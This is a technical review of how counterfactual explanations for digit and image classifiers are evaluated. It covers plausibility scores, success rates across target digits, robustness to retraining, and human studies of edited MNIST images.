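The formula contains no information about digits, so an unedited 9 scores as well as a 4. Blurring an image usually improves its score because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike. A faint haze barely changes the score. If the toy classifier's haze has no spatial pattern, it lowers a typical digit's score from 0.72 to about 0.71.

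Kareem and colleagues also tried the absolute difference between the original's score and the edit's, where lower is better. Bad edits can do well on this version even more easily, because an unchanged image gets a perfect zero. They propose Moran's I mainly to filter out some kinds of bad image, which seems the right use for it.

### Three methods on three datasets

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods to see which scores reward tiny, noise-like changes. One was a gradient search based on Wachter and colleagues' loss, which tends to make such changes. The others were the prototype method and ECINN, their own invertible network. ECINN explains its own classifications, while the other two explained those of a convolutional network, so some of the differences between methods may come from the classifiers.

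The simplest dataset was FakeMNIST, an altered version of MNIST in which the right edit is known. Each image has a random label unrelated to its digit, and ten pixels in the top left corner encode that label. A good edit changes those pixels and leaves the digit alone. The other datasets were ordinary MNIST and CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs in which the edits added or removed make-up.

The table gives averages over edits that changed the classifier's answer. Size is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms, and lower values are better in every column except the last.

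| Data and method | Size | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST, gradient search | 11.6 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| FakeMNIST, prototype | 47.4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
| FakeMNIST, ECINN | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 99.98% |
| MNIST, gradient search | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73.4% |
| MNIST, prototype | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 37.7% |
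| MNIST, ECINN | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93.1% |
| Faces, gradient search | 147.0 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Faces, prototype | 344.0 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| Faces, ECINN | 684.3 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

On FakeMNIST, ECINN ranked first on every score. The LVS results explain why, because ECINN's edits had a high value for the artificial label and zero for the digit, while the other two methods changed the digit as well. But this is an easy test for the scores. The correct edit is very small and leaves a real digit untouched, so a method doesn't have to choose between a small edit and a plausible one.

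On MNIST, the gradient search scored better than ECINN on size and FID, although its images were harder to recognise as their target digits. The whole-test-set version of FID can be expected to misrank the methods in this way. On the faces, ECINN had the best FID, while the gradient search did better on size, IM1 and IM2. The three methods' IM1 and IM2 values were so close that Hvilshøj and colleagues consider both scores of little use for the faces. Only the oracle score ranked ECINN first on all three datasets. ECINN also did better on LVS for the faces, where its edits affected predictions about make-up and lipstick more than predictions about smiling.

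Outside FakeMNIST, however, Hvilshøj and colleagues judged whether a score was "wrong" only by how the images looked to them, and they did not run a study with other people. Their two new scores also favour their own method. The strongest evidence is the size comparison, which needs little judgement. In one example, the distance for an edited 7 that still looked like a 7 was about a tenth of the distance for one that looked like the intended 9.

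Hvilshøj and colleagues also scored the same MNIST edits twice, with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5 (as in the table) and then from 0 to 1, training new scoring networks for each scale. The best method on each score stayed the same, but the values changed considerably. ECINN's IM2, multiplied by 100, rose from 0.17 to 1.47. A reader who compared 1.47 with the prototype method's 0.53 on the first scale would wrongly conclude that the prototype method did better. They think that this partly explains why IM2 values in two earlier papers differ by about a factor of ten.

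The gradient search's oracle score for the same edits fell from 73.4% to 48.3% when a different oracle was used. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either side, so they don't cover the effect of training a different oracle. When Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten sets of networks, the differences between the methods remained significant. The oracle score can therefore rank methods, but a percentage from a single oracle means little on its own.

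### Testing every target digit

Many studies leave out difficult target digits or let the method choose the target. Kareem and colleagues instead tried every possible target for 100 images on each of six MNIST classifiers. They tested a gradient search and the prototype method, both from the Alibi software library. They also tested Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, which use a generative adversarial network in their search.

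The second column of the table gives the share of attempts that reached the intended digit within the allowed number of steps. The third gives the share of images for which at least one of the nine targets worked. The other columns are averages over successful edits.

| Method | All targets | At least one target | IM1 | SSIM | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
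| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gradient search | 60.6% | 76.6% | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Prototype | 67.2% | 100% | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The prototype method never failed when it could change the digit to any other class, but it missed about a third of the targets when the experimenters chose the class. Its original version picks the class with the nearest prototype, so testing it that way would not reveal these failures.

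The gradient search's success rates are probably too low. It failed on almost every attempt for one of the six classifiers, which Kareem and colleagues had converted between two software formats. If it never succeeded on that classifier, its success rates on the other five were about 73% for all targets and 92% for at least one.

Some images or classifiers must have been hard for PIECE whatever the target. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, PIECE would have reached at least one of the nine targets for about 94% of images, but it did so for only 79%.

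The target digit also made a large difference. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 5 into a 6 in 55%. It turned a 7 into a 6 in only 9%, and succeeded in 10% of attempts for both 0 to 1 and 7 to 0. Kareem and colleagues attribute the easy cases to visual similarity, but similarity can't explain all of the results, because PIECE turned a 9 into a 4 in only 33% of attempts. (They also name 0 to 7 as a difficult pair, although its 31% success rate is above PIECE's average.)

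The rates for individual pairs are rough. All nine rates for an original 8 are, after rounding, multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from only 15 attempts. Even so, a benchmark that tests a single pair could easily give a misleading impression of a method. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses one pair of classes from each dataset that has more than two classes, including a set of 8-by-8-pixel digits. This makes the datasets easier to compare but can't show whether a method's success depends on the digits chosen.

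Some failures were timeouts, where the search ran out of steps before reaching the target. Excluding them raised PIECE's success rate from 57% to 78% for 4 to 9, from 55% to 74% for 5 to 6, and from 9% to 17% for 7 to 6. Some of the timed-out attempts might have succeeded with a longer search, but no pair reached 100% even without timeouts. Kareem and colleagues suggest that poor settings and bugs in the original software caused some other failures. In several runs of the three generative methods, the loss kept increasing, a sign that the search was stuck.

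Success rates therefore depend on the implementation and its step limit as much as on the algorithm. Timeouts should still count as failures in the main success rate, because someone who asks for a 4 and gets nothing has no explanation.

### How little the scores agree

In Kareem and colleagues' test, the prototype method makes the most plausible edits by average IM1 but the least plausible by SSIM and Moran's I. Its SSIM is 0.14, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for the other methods.

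Stray marks in the background may explain much of the conflict. Marks in a checkerboard pattern lower Moran's I, and marks on blank areas lower SSIM sharply. IM1 hardly penalises stray marks if both of its autoencoders rebuild them or both leave them out. The prototype edits had an average L2 size of 23.7. Erasing a typical digit and drawing another with no overlap would give only about 12.7 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so either the prototype method also changed a lot of the background or Kareem and colleagues measured size on another scale.

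The IM1 averages are also unstable. For the three generative methods they lie between 3.0 and 3.5, with standard deviations of about 10. Since IM1 can't be negative, a few very large ratios must be raising the averages, so medians would have been more informative. Such ratios can occur when the original digit's autoencoder has an error close to zero.

Kareem and colleagues compared the scores image by image using Spearman rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rank the images in exactly the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and values near 0 mean the rankings are unrelated. Low IM1 and high SSIM both indicate a good edit, so the correlation between them would be negative if they agreed. On MNIST, it was 0.014, which is practically zero and was statistically significant only because the sample contained 22,877 images. Moran's I and SSIM, where high values are good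 for both, had a correlation of 0.262.

The second correlation indicates weak agreement at most. The prototype edits form a separate group with low values on both scores, which can produce a positive correlation even if the scores disagree about every edit made by the other four methods. Correlations within each method would show whether this grouping explains the result. The sample is larger than the roughly 15,400 successful edits implied by the success rates, so it probably includes failed ones. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding correlations were −0.066 and 0.17.

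A low correlation between two scores could mean that they capture different aspects of plausibility, as Kareem and colleagues conclude, or that one of them is mostly noise. Moran's I and SSIM do measure different things, but correlations alone can't rule out noise. Tests with a known answer, such as FakeMNIST and Schut and colleagues' comparison with EMNIST, are therefore more useful.

### Averages that leave out the failures

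Both studies average most of their scores over successful edits only. This favours methods that fail often, although excluding failed edits seems reasonable because they are not counterfactuals.

Suppose one method succeeds on only the 30 easiest of 100 edits, with an average size of 2. A second method makes the same 30 edits at the same size and also succeeds on the 70 harder ones, with an average size of 5. The second method's overall average is 4.1, about twice the first's, even though it did no worse on any image.

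Samoilescu and colleagues, working with tabular data, warn that comparing methods only on inputs where both succeeded can still favour the method that fails more. If one method changes a single value and fails when that isn't enough, the comparison will include only inputs where a single change works.

Including failed edits in the score can also mislead. On census records where the two classes overlap heavily, LORE, an earlier method, produced the intended class in only 18% of cases, compared with 99% for Samoilescu and colleagues' method. LORE still scored slightly better on resemblance to the target class, because its failed edits remained realistic records. For digits, the equivalent would be a method that often returned the original 9 and scored well because the image was clean.

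PIECE ties for the best average SSIM and Moran's I in Kareem and colleagues' test, but those averages cover only the 27% of its attempts that succeeded, compared with 69% for C-Min-Edit. If PIECE tends to fail on difficult pairs, its averages come from an easier set of tasks and may overstate its quality.

A simple improvement is to multiply the validity rate by the oracle score of the valid edits, which gives the share of all attempts that pass both tests. On FakeMNIST, the prototype method changed the classifier's answer in 84% of attempts, compared with 68% for the gradient search. But only 47% of the prototype method's attempts also passed the oracle test, compared with 60% for the gradient search.

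### When the classifier scores its own explanation

Another weakness of the CounterFlow test was that its FID used features from the classifier being explained. An edit that changes a 9's label to 4 must change those features, usually making them more like those of real 4s. If an adversarial example's features exactly matched those of a real 4, the two images would have the same effect on FID.

These features are convenient for digits because the Inception network normally used for FID takes much larger images. Van Looveren and Klaise also used them for their statistical test. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe their feature network as identical to the one whose predictions the gradient search and the prototype method explained. ECINN's edits were made for a different network, which may be another reason the gradient search beat ECINN on FID for MNIST.

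A separately trained network would be a better source of features. If it has the same architecture and training data, it may still share some of the first classifier's weaknesses, so a different architecture would be safer. An autoencoder used for IM1 should likewise be separate from any autoencoder used to make the edit. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained separate ones for this reason.

### Which scores to report together

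Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend pairing a realism score such as FID with LVS or the oracle score, and comparing size only between methods that do about equally well on both. This prevents a method from winning with invisible changes. Taken together with Kareem and colleagues' results, it suggests a fairly short list for MNIST:

- Success over all attempts for every pair of digits, with timeouts counted as failures and also listed separately.
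- The oracle score of the valid edits, averaged over several separately trained oracles.
- FID between the edits and real images of the target digit, using features from an independent network.
- The two reconstruction errors behind IM1, along with their ratio.
- The size of the edits, compared for the same originals and targets, with the number of cases where both methods succeeded.

Adding SSIM or Moran's I can help catch stray marks and checkerboard patterns, but a good value on either is weak evidence that the image shows the right digit. IM2 is not worth including. All of these scores need to be reported with the pixel scale, and results from different papers are comparable only if they were computed with the same scoring networks.

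Adding more scores will rarely identify a single best method. Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, mostly tabular, and found that none was best on every measure. For digits, the oracle score deserves the most weight when scores conflict, because it was the only one in Hvilshøj and colleagues' main comparison that never ranked the noise-like edits first. But it depends on a network that can be fooled, so images with high scores still need to be inspected.

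## Whether the edit survives noise, retraining and other classifiers

The smallest edit stops at the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can restore the old label. Three tests measure this fragility, each under a different kind of disturbance. In the formulas, f is the classifier, t is the target digit, and G is the method that turns an original image x into a counterfactual x′ = G(x).

- The noise test disturbs the counterfactual. Survival is Pr[f(x′ + η) = t], where η is random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel.
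- The shifted-original test disturbs the original by a small amount κ and runs the method again. Instability is ‖G(x + κ) − G(x)‖² / ‖G(x) − x‖².
- The retraining test replaces the classifier. Survival is Pr[f′(x′) = t], where f′ comes from a stated collection of replacements, such as networks with a new random seed, new training data or a new architecture.

### What a safety margin costs

An edit can go past the decision boundary to gain a margin m, which is the target class's logit minus the highest other logit. If retraining shifts this margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, the chance that the edit stays valid is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

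For the toy classifier, an edit needs an L2 size of 1 to reach the boundary, and each further 1.4 of margin adds 1 to the required size. The table uses s = 0.35.

| Margin | Chance of staying valid | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| s | 84% | 1.25 |
| 2s | 98% | 1.50 |
| 3s | 99.9% | 1.75 |

For any linear classifier, adding a margin increases the edit's size by a proportion equal to the margin divided by the original's lead. If the 9 had led by 14 instead of 1.4, a margin of 2s would have made the edit only 5% larger.

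Random noise mostly cancels out, so the noise test is much easier to pass. Ignoring the pixel limits, noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes the toy classifier's lead by 0.14, so an edit with a margin of 0.28 survives 98% of the time. Reaching that margin takes an edit of L2 size 1.2, less than half the noise's size of about 2.8.

Retraining can undo the edit more often than the table suggests, because the search chose the edit to suit the old weights and the average shift need not be zero. Suppose a replacement gives the original the same lead of 1.4 and has weights of the same L2 norm, but shares only half of the old pattern (w′ · w is half of ‖w‖²). The edit of size 1.2 then lowers the new lead by 0.84, which leaves the 9 ahead by 0.56, so the edit fails against this replacement even though it survives noise 98% of the time.

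### Evidence from digits

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* introduces a method called PSCE, which looks for an edit that many versions of one network accept. Its Bayesian network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so drawing a set of weights gives a slightly different classifier each time. The method aims for two conditions:

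- A counterfactual is δ-safe if the target's average probability across these versions is above 1 − δ.
- It is ε-robust if the variance of that probability is at most ε.

The paper's 9-to-8 example meets both conditions with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The variance condition matters because the versions can disagree even when their average is high. If 95% of the versions give the 8 a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.95, but the variance is 0.0475, which is above the limit of 0.01.

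The paper also proves a guarantee for later updates to the network:

new average probability ≥ old average probability − 2√(KL/2),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution over weights has moved. An edit that starts at 0.95 stays at or above 0.5 as long as KL is at most 0.101. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a quantity between 0 and 1. Without it, the limit would be 0.405.)

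This limit is strict for a whole network because the divergence adds up over all the weights. The paper's Bayesian MNIST network has 21,840 weights and biases. If each parameter's mean shifted by the same fraction of its standard deviation, and the standard deviations stayed the same, a KL divergence of 0.101 would allow a shift of only about 0.3% of a standard deviation. The guarantee can therefore cover gentle fine-tuning, but it is unlikely to be useful for retraining from a new seed.

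The published check of the guarantee used a table of breast-cancer measurements. The experimenters added training data 1% at a time and updated only the last layer, at a very low learning rate. The counterfactual's probability stayed above 0.997, higher than the guaranteed minimum of about 0.97 to 0.98.

For MNIST, the paper reports the shifted-original test with κ = 0.001, and the table gives the test's results for the Bayesian network. BayesCF is another Bayesian method. ROAR protects an edit against the worst small change to a classifier's parameters.

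| Method | Validity | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| PSCE | 98.2% | 0.78 |
| ROAR | 52.8% | 0.88 |
| Schut and colleagues | 96.0% | 0.90 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 47.0% | 1.00 |
| BayesCF | 67.6% | 1.02 |

PSCE does best, but none of these scores is good. An instability of 0.78 means that a nearly invisible shift in the original moved the counterfactual by 88% of the edit's L2 size. This assumes that the "1e-3" in the paper's label is the shift and not a multiplier. Some of the movement may come from the random weights, which can send two searches from the same image in different directions. Running each search twice with κ = 0 would measure that effect.

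These MNIST scores do not measure whether an edit survives retraining. The oracle score comes closer because it is in effect a retraining test with one replacement classifier, but it depends heavily on which oracle the experimenters use.

### Evidence from tables of data

Larger retraining experiments have used tabular data. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues made counterfactuals for networks trained on six datasets, mostly medical and credit records. They then trained 100 replacement networks with new random seeds and another 100 with one record missing from the training data. The table shows the range of survival rates across datasets, calculated from the paper's failure rates.

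| Method | One record removed | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest L2 edit | 36–73% | 23–70% |
| The same edit after Stable Neighbor Search | 98–100% | 87–100% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes | 52–89% | 46–82% |
| Search over a VAE's code | 80–100% | 65–99% |

When the network was retrained with a new seed, the smallest edits still worked less than half the time on four of the six datasets. Fitting the edits too closely to the old network can explain a rate this low, while a shift between the networks that averages zero cannot.

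Larger edits did not reliably fail less often. Within each dataset, edit size accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variation in failure rates. Black and colleagues explain that moving an edit away from one boundary of a deep network can bring it closer to another. In a digit classifier, an edit that goes well past the boundary between 9 and 4 might approach the region classified as a third digit.

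Stable Neighbor Search looks for a nearby point where the classifier's confidence is high and changes slowly. It starts from an existing counterfactual and maximises the target class's average probability along the straight line from an input of all zeros to the new point. For a digit with blank pixels at zero, this line would show the same image at increasing contrast, so the search would favour a 4 that the classifier recognises even when it is faint. The edits survived more often but were also larger, by amounts that varied widely between datasets. The smallest edits grew by 17% on one dataset and became more than 15 times as large on HELOC, a set of credit records.

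In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) let the user control this trade-off directly. They train 40 classifiers on resampled data and record the average probability that these give each training example. They then train a normalizing flow, an invertible generative model, to learn what examples look like at each average. To make a counterfactual, they search for the smallest change that produces a typical example with an average of at least γ, which the user sets.

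On HELOC, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the edits' survival rate from 92.9% to 97.7% on networks trained on separate resampled data, but also made the edits 48% larger in L1. A similar flow-based method without the consensus requirement reached 65.4%. Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum share of classifiers that agree, but the calculation uses the classifiers' average probability for the target class. An average of 0.7 could mean that all 40 classifiers give the target a probability of about 0.7, or that 28 give it nearly 1 and 12 give it nearly 0.

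According to Xu and Wu's summary, Virgolin and Fracaros distinguish disturbances to the features an edit changes from disturbances to the rest. They found that robustness to the first kind was more reliable and took less computation. This may not hold for digits, where a sparse edit leaves nearly all the pixels unchanged. If the toy classifier's edit changes 28 pixels, noise with σ = 0.1 in those pixels typically moves the lead by 0.03, while the same noise in the other 756 moves it by 0.14.

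### Robust to which change?

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against the same replacements in *Robust to Which Model Change?* (September 2026). They used four tabular datasets and, for each original network, made 25 replacements of each of eight kinds. The table shows how often each kind changed the network's predictions on ordinary test data.

| Change | Predictions that changed |
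|---|---|
| Resampled training data | 4.92% |
| New architecture | 4.69% |
| New random seed | 4.57% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| New training settings | 3.10% |
| Training data added | 2.18% |
| Training data deleted | 1.87% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

Several formal guarantees cover small changes to the weights, which altered the predictions least. On breast-cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS, a method with such a guarantee, survived these changes. Only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new seed, but this does not violate the guarantee because it does not cover those changes.

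Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that published robustness scores are not comparable, because researchers chose their own replacement models for testing each method. For example, on HELOC, the April 2026 study reported 78.6% survival for the default version of a method called RobX when the training data was resampled, while the September comparison found at least 99.4% for both versions of RobX on every dataset and every kind of change. The two studies set RobX's threshold differently and retrained their networks on different data.

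RobX uses a form of the noise test to predict whether an edit will survive retraining. It adds random noise to a candidate many times, then subtracts the standard deviation of the target class's probability from its average. If the result is too low, it moves the candidate towards a real example of the target class that passes the test. RobX was the most robust method in the September comparison, but its strict version also made the largest edits. The noise check may explain only part of this robustness, since the toy classifier's haze also passes a noise test. Moving towards a real example could matter more for digits.

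### An impossibility result

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can pass a strict version of the shifted-original test for every classifier. Their theorem covers methods that return one direction of change for each original, such as the edit x′ − x. It considers two requirements:

- Recourse sensitivity: if any input within a distance δ would get the wanted result, the direction must point to such an input.
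- Continuity: the direction must not jump when the original changes slightly.

The theorem assumes that whether the user is satisfied depends only on the classifier's outputs before and after the change. It also assumes that some change in output would satisfy a user who was not already satisfied, and that the allowed inputs include a straight path longer than δ. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous classifier for which no method meets both requirements.

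A one-dimensional example shows why edits of size at most δ cannot always both reach the target class and vary continuously with the input. Suppose the target class contains every position on a line at least 1 away from zero, and δ is 1.5. From −0.9, an edit can reach only the target region on the left, so it must be negative. From 0.9, it must be positive. A continuous edit would therefore be zero at some starting position in between, leaving that input outside the target class.

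The assumptions hold for digits, since the straight path from a blank image to a fully inked one has a length of 28. The theorem applies even though nobody has to carry out a digit edit, because recourse sensitivity here requires only the direction of a valid counterfactual when one exists within the size limit. But the theorem proves only that a troublesome classifier exists, so a particular digit classifier may not be one.

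Fokkema and colleagues also show that this problem does not arise if the target region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its images stays inside it. The nearest counterfactual is then unique and changes continuously with the original. A classifier with ten linear logits meets this condition for any single target digit. But if the target is any digit except 9, the region combines those of nine digits and is usually not convex. A slight change to the original can then switch the nearest counterfactual from a 4 to a 7.

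With neural networks, similar images are not guaranteed to receive similar edits even when the target digit is fixed, and Fokkema and colleagues expect this problem in most non-trivial models. Originals with two equally close counterfactuals are rare, but images on either side of such a tie can receive very different edits. The researchers suggest returning a set of options. For a 9 about equally close to an open-topped 4 and a closed-topped 4, this would mean showing both.

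Xu and Wu propose comparing the sizes of the two edits instead of their positions, so that such jumps do not count against the method. This test is very lenient, because if two originals have the same label and the search finds the true minimum for both, the sizes cannot differ by more than the distance between the originals. A larger difference would mean that the search had failed, but edits can be similar in size without the explanations being alike.

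### Whether an explanation needs to survive

An edit that explains one fixed classifier does not need to work on its replacements. If a haze makes the toy classifier output 4, that is a weakness of the toy classifier even if it is later replaced. Searching only for edits that work on many networks would hide this weakness and instead show what networks trained on these digits have in common.

Survival matters more when a user, such as a postal service, retrains its classifier every month and wants explanations that hold after retraining. It can also help interpret an edit. If none of 25 networks trained from new seeds assigns the edited image to the target class, the edit probably depends on something peculiar to the original network. If all of them do, the cause could be a real stroke or a faint pattern that every network learned from the same data, so survival alone does not show that an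 edit is sensible.

For a fixed classifier, it makes sense to find the smallest edit first and then measure whether it survives. A small margin is useful because the edit should at least survive rounding. Any larger margin moves the image away from the point where the classifier's answer changed, so a larger edit should appear alongside the smallest one rather than replace it.

### A minimal retraining test for digits

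A modest version of Kostrzewa and Zięba's protocol would work for MNIST:

1. Train five base classifiers from different seeds. For each one, take ten correctly classified test images of every digit and request all nine other digits, which makes 900 edits.
2. Save each edit as an ordinary image file, along with versions that continue to two or three fixed margins.
3. For each base classifier, train 25 replacements with new seeds, 25 on resampled training data and 25 with other architectures. Keep all of them out of the search and its tuning.
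4. Give every saved image to every replacement, and record whether the answer is the target, the original digit or a third digit.
5. Give the replacements the unedited originals and real images of the target digits as controls.

The third-digit category can only occur in problems with more than two classes. The two-class datasets in the September comparison could not include a case such as a 9 edited into a 4 that is then classified as a 7.

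The results should include the share of requests that produced an edit, the share of those edits that were valid for the base classifier, and the share of valid edits that survived each kind of change. Multiplying the three gives the share of requests that ended in a lasting counterfactual. In the September comparison, 93.1% of the valid edits from a version of ROAR survived on a wine dataset, but only 72.8% of its edits were valid, so the share of lasting counterfactuals was 67.8%. Uncertainty estimates should use a sample size of five, the number of base classifiers, because all the edits for one classifier depend on the same network.

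Real 4s are useful controls because good MNIST networks rarely disagree about real digits. Two networks that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of the test images, so nearly all real 4s should keep their label when the network changes. If some edits survive much more often than others of the same size, comparing them with the real 4s would help to separate edits that draw a recognisable stroke from edits that work only because of one network's weights.

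## How people read and make digit edits

An automatic score can only estimate how an edit looks to a person. Studies with people can test this directly, but they measure four different things:

- Recognition: which digit people see in the edited image.
- Approval: whether they find the edit sensible as an explanation.
- Prediction: whether seeing edits helps them predict the classifier's answers to new images.
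- Production: what edit they would make themselves.

A good result on one measure of edit quality does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, people may approve of an edit that opens the loop of a 9 and lengthens its horizontal stroke, even if the classifier uses only the stroke. They will then wrongly predict that the classifier will label any open-topped 9 as a 4.

### Which digit people see

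Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested recognition with 201 people and 75 MNIST digits. Each person named the digit in 25 images, all from one of three sets: unaltered digits, edits made by the greedy search of Papernot and colleagues, or edits made by hand. A member of the research team made the hand edits, trying to change as few pixels as possible while making both people and a robust network misread the digit. This editor could see the network's predictions while working.

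| Images | Pixels changed | Answers that named the original digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 95% |
| Greedy search | 4.90% (about 38) | 97% |
| Edited by hand | 4.48% (about 35) | 3% |

The two kinds of edit changed nearly the same number of pixels but had opposite effects on people. The hand edits also show that an edit can be sparse, change a robust network's answer and change what people see. The greedy search left the original digit legible because of where it put the ink, since the hand editor did better with slightly fewer pixels. (Sharif and colleagues do not report how often people and the network agreed on the new digit, which a readable counterfactual would also require.)

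L2 has the same weakness as a pixel count. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a real 7 and a real 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in every pixel has an L2 size of about 4.2, ignoring the limits on pixel values, yet a person could still read the 7 through it.

Sharif and colleagues compared edits of the same L2 size on the CIFAR-10 photographs. People named the original object 89% of the time when the edits preserved the image's structure and 57% of the time when the edits disrupted it.

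### Edits that people notice and classifiers ignore

A haze changes the classifier's answer without changing the digit people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small edits that do the reverse, changing the digit people see but not the classifier's answer. These edits reveal changes that the classifier does not respond to, though they are not counterfactuals in the sense used here.

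Their method for making sparse edits does not use a classifier:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and compare it with training images of other digits, after shifting and rotating them slightly to line up with it.
2. Choose the closest one, perhaps a 3, and find the pixels where the two images differ.
3. Group those pixels into patches, and apply only some of the patches to the 8.

Tramèr and colleagues made edits, some automatically and some by hand, that changed no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on the same new digit.

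| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sparse, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The successful sparse edits changed an average of 25.9 pixels. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digit images.

The next table shows how often four of the tested classifiers agreed with people about the new digit. It includes only automatic edits that changed people's answers.

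| Classifier | Sparse edits | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, limit of 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often on every kind of edit. The middle column seems to include only 21 edits, so its 5% probably represents a single image, but the other columns show the same pattern.

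Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that is proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any edit of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 50 edits made by hand, its answers matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but calling the network 87% accurate under such edits assumes that they never change the digit. A change of 0.4 can turn blank paper mid-grey and fade full ink from 1 to 0.6, which is evidently enough to redraw many digits.

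### Why no fixed norm can replace a person

A limit on the size of edits that a classifier should ignore can be too large for one edit and too small for another. If a well-placed edit of size 2 makes people read a 3 as a 5, a classifier trained to ignore all edits up to size 3 will miss the change. Lowering the limit to 1 fixes this, but the classifier may then respond to a haze of size 1.5 that doesn't change how people read the digit.

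A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always matches human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If every image were closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of another digit, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

This complicates the case for adversarial training, which makes a classifier's smallest edits easier to read. As the edit grows, people may see the new digit well before the classifier's answer changes. The finished edit will then look convincing but contain more changes than people need to see the new digit. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against larger edits reduced the classifier's agreement with people, starting at limits below 0.1 per pixel. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped,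 but networks trained to resist large edits still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Which classifiers see digits as people do

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared classifiers by generating images on which they disagreed. To make an image that classifier A reads as a 7 and classifier B reads as a 3, they started from random noise and increased the smallest of four numbers:

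- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

The score is the lowest of the four values, so values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.7, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. The probabilities for different digits don't have to add up to 1, so a classifier can give a high probability to two digits in one image, or to none.

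Thirty people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. Golan and colleagues then correlated the ratings with the answers of nine classifiers, and the analysis-by-synthesis classifier matched people best. People usually saw no digit in images designed to cause disagreement between two classifiers trained only to tell digits apart.

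Analysis by synthesis therefore did well in Golan and colleagues' test and badly in Tramèr and colleagues' test. Much of the difference comes from the images: a classifier scores worse in Golan and colleagues' test if it recognises digits in meaningless patterns, and in Tramèr and colleagues' test if it misses a small change to a real digit. No classifier in Golan and colleagues' test predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On the ordinary digits, classifiers trained only to tell digits apart matched people better than analysis by synthesis did. Whether a classifier appears to read digits as people do therefore depends on which images the test includes.

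### The edits people make themselves

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make the edits. They trained a convolutional network that misclassified 107 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, and chose 50 of those at random. Forty-two computer science students edited all 50, using a pen and an eraser on an enlarged copy of each image.

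The instructions included both the network's answer and the correct one. For example, a participant might be told that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3 and asked to edit the image to help the network label it a 5. Half of the participants received only this instruction, while the other half also had to make the smallest possible changes.

Delaney and colleagues compared the results with those of four methods described in earlier sections: the search of Wachter and colleagues, the contrastive method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and REVISE. People made larger edits than the first three methods under both L1 and L2. REVISE's edits were larger than people's under L1 and about the same size under L2. Asking people for the smallest possible changes made their edits significantly smaller, but still larger than the machine-made ones.

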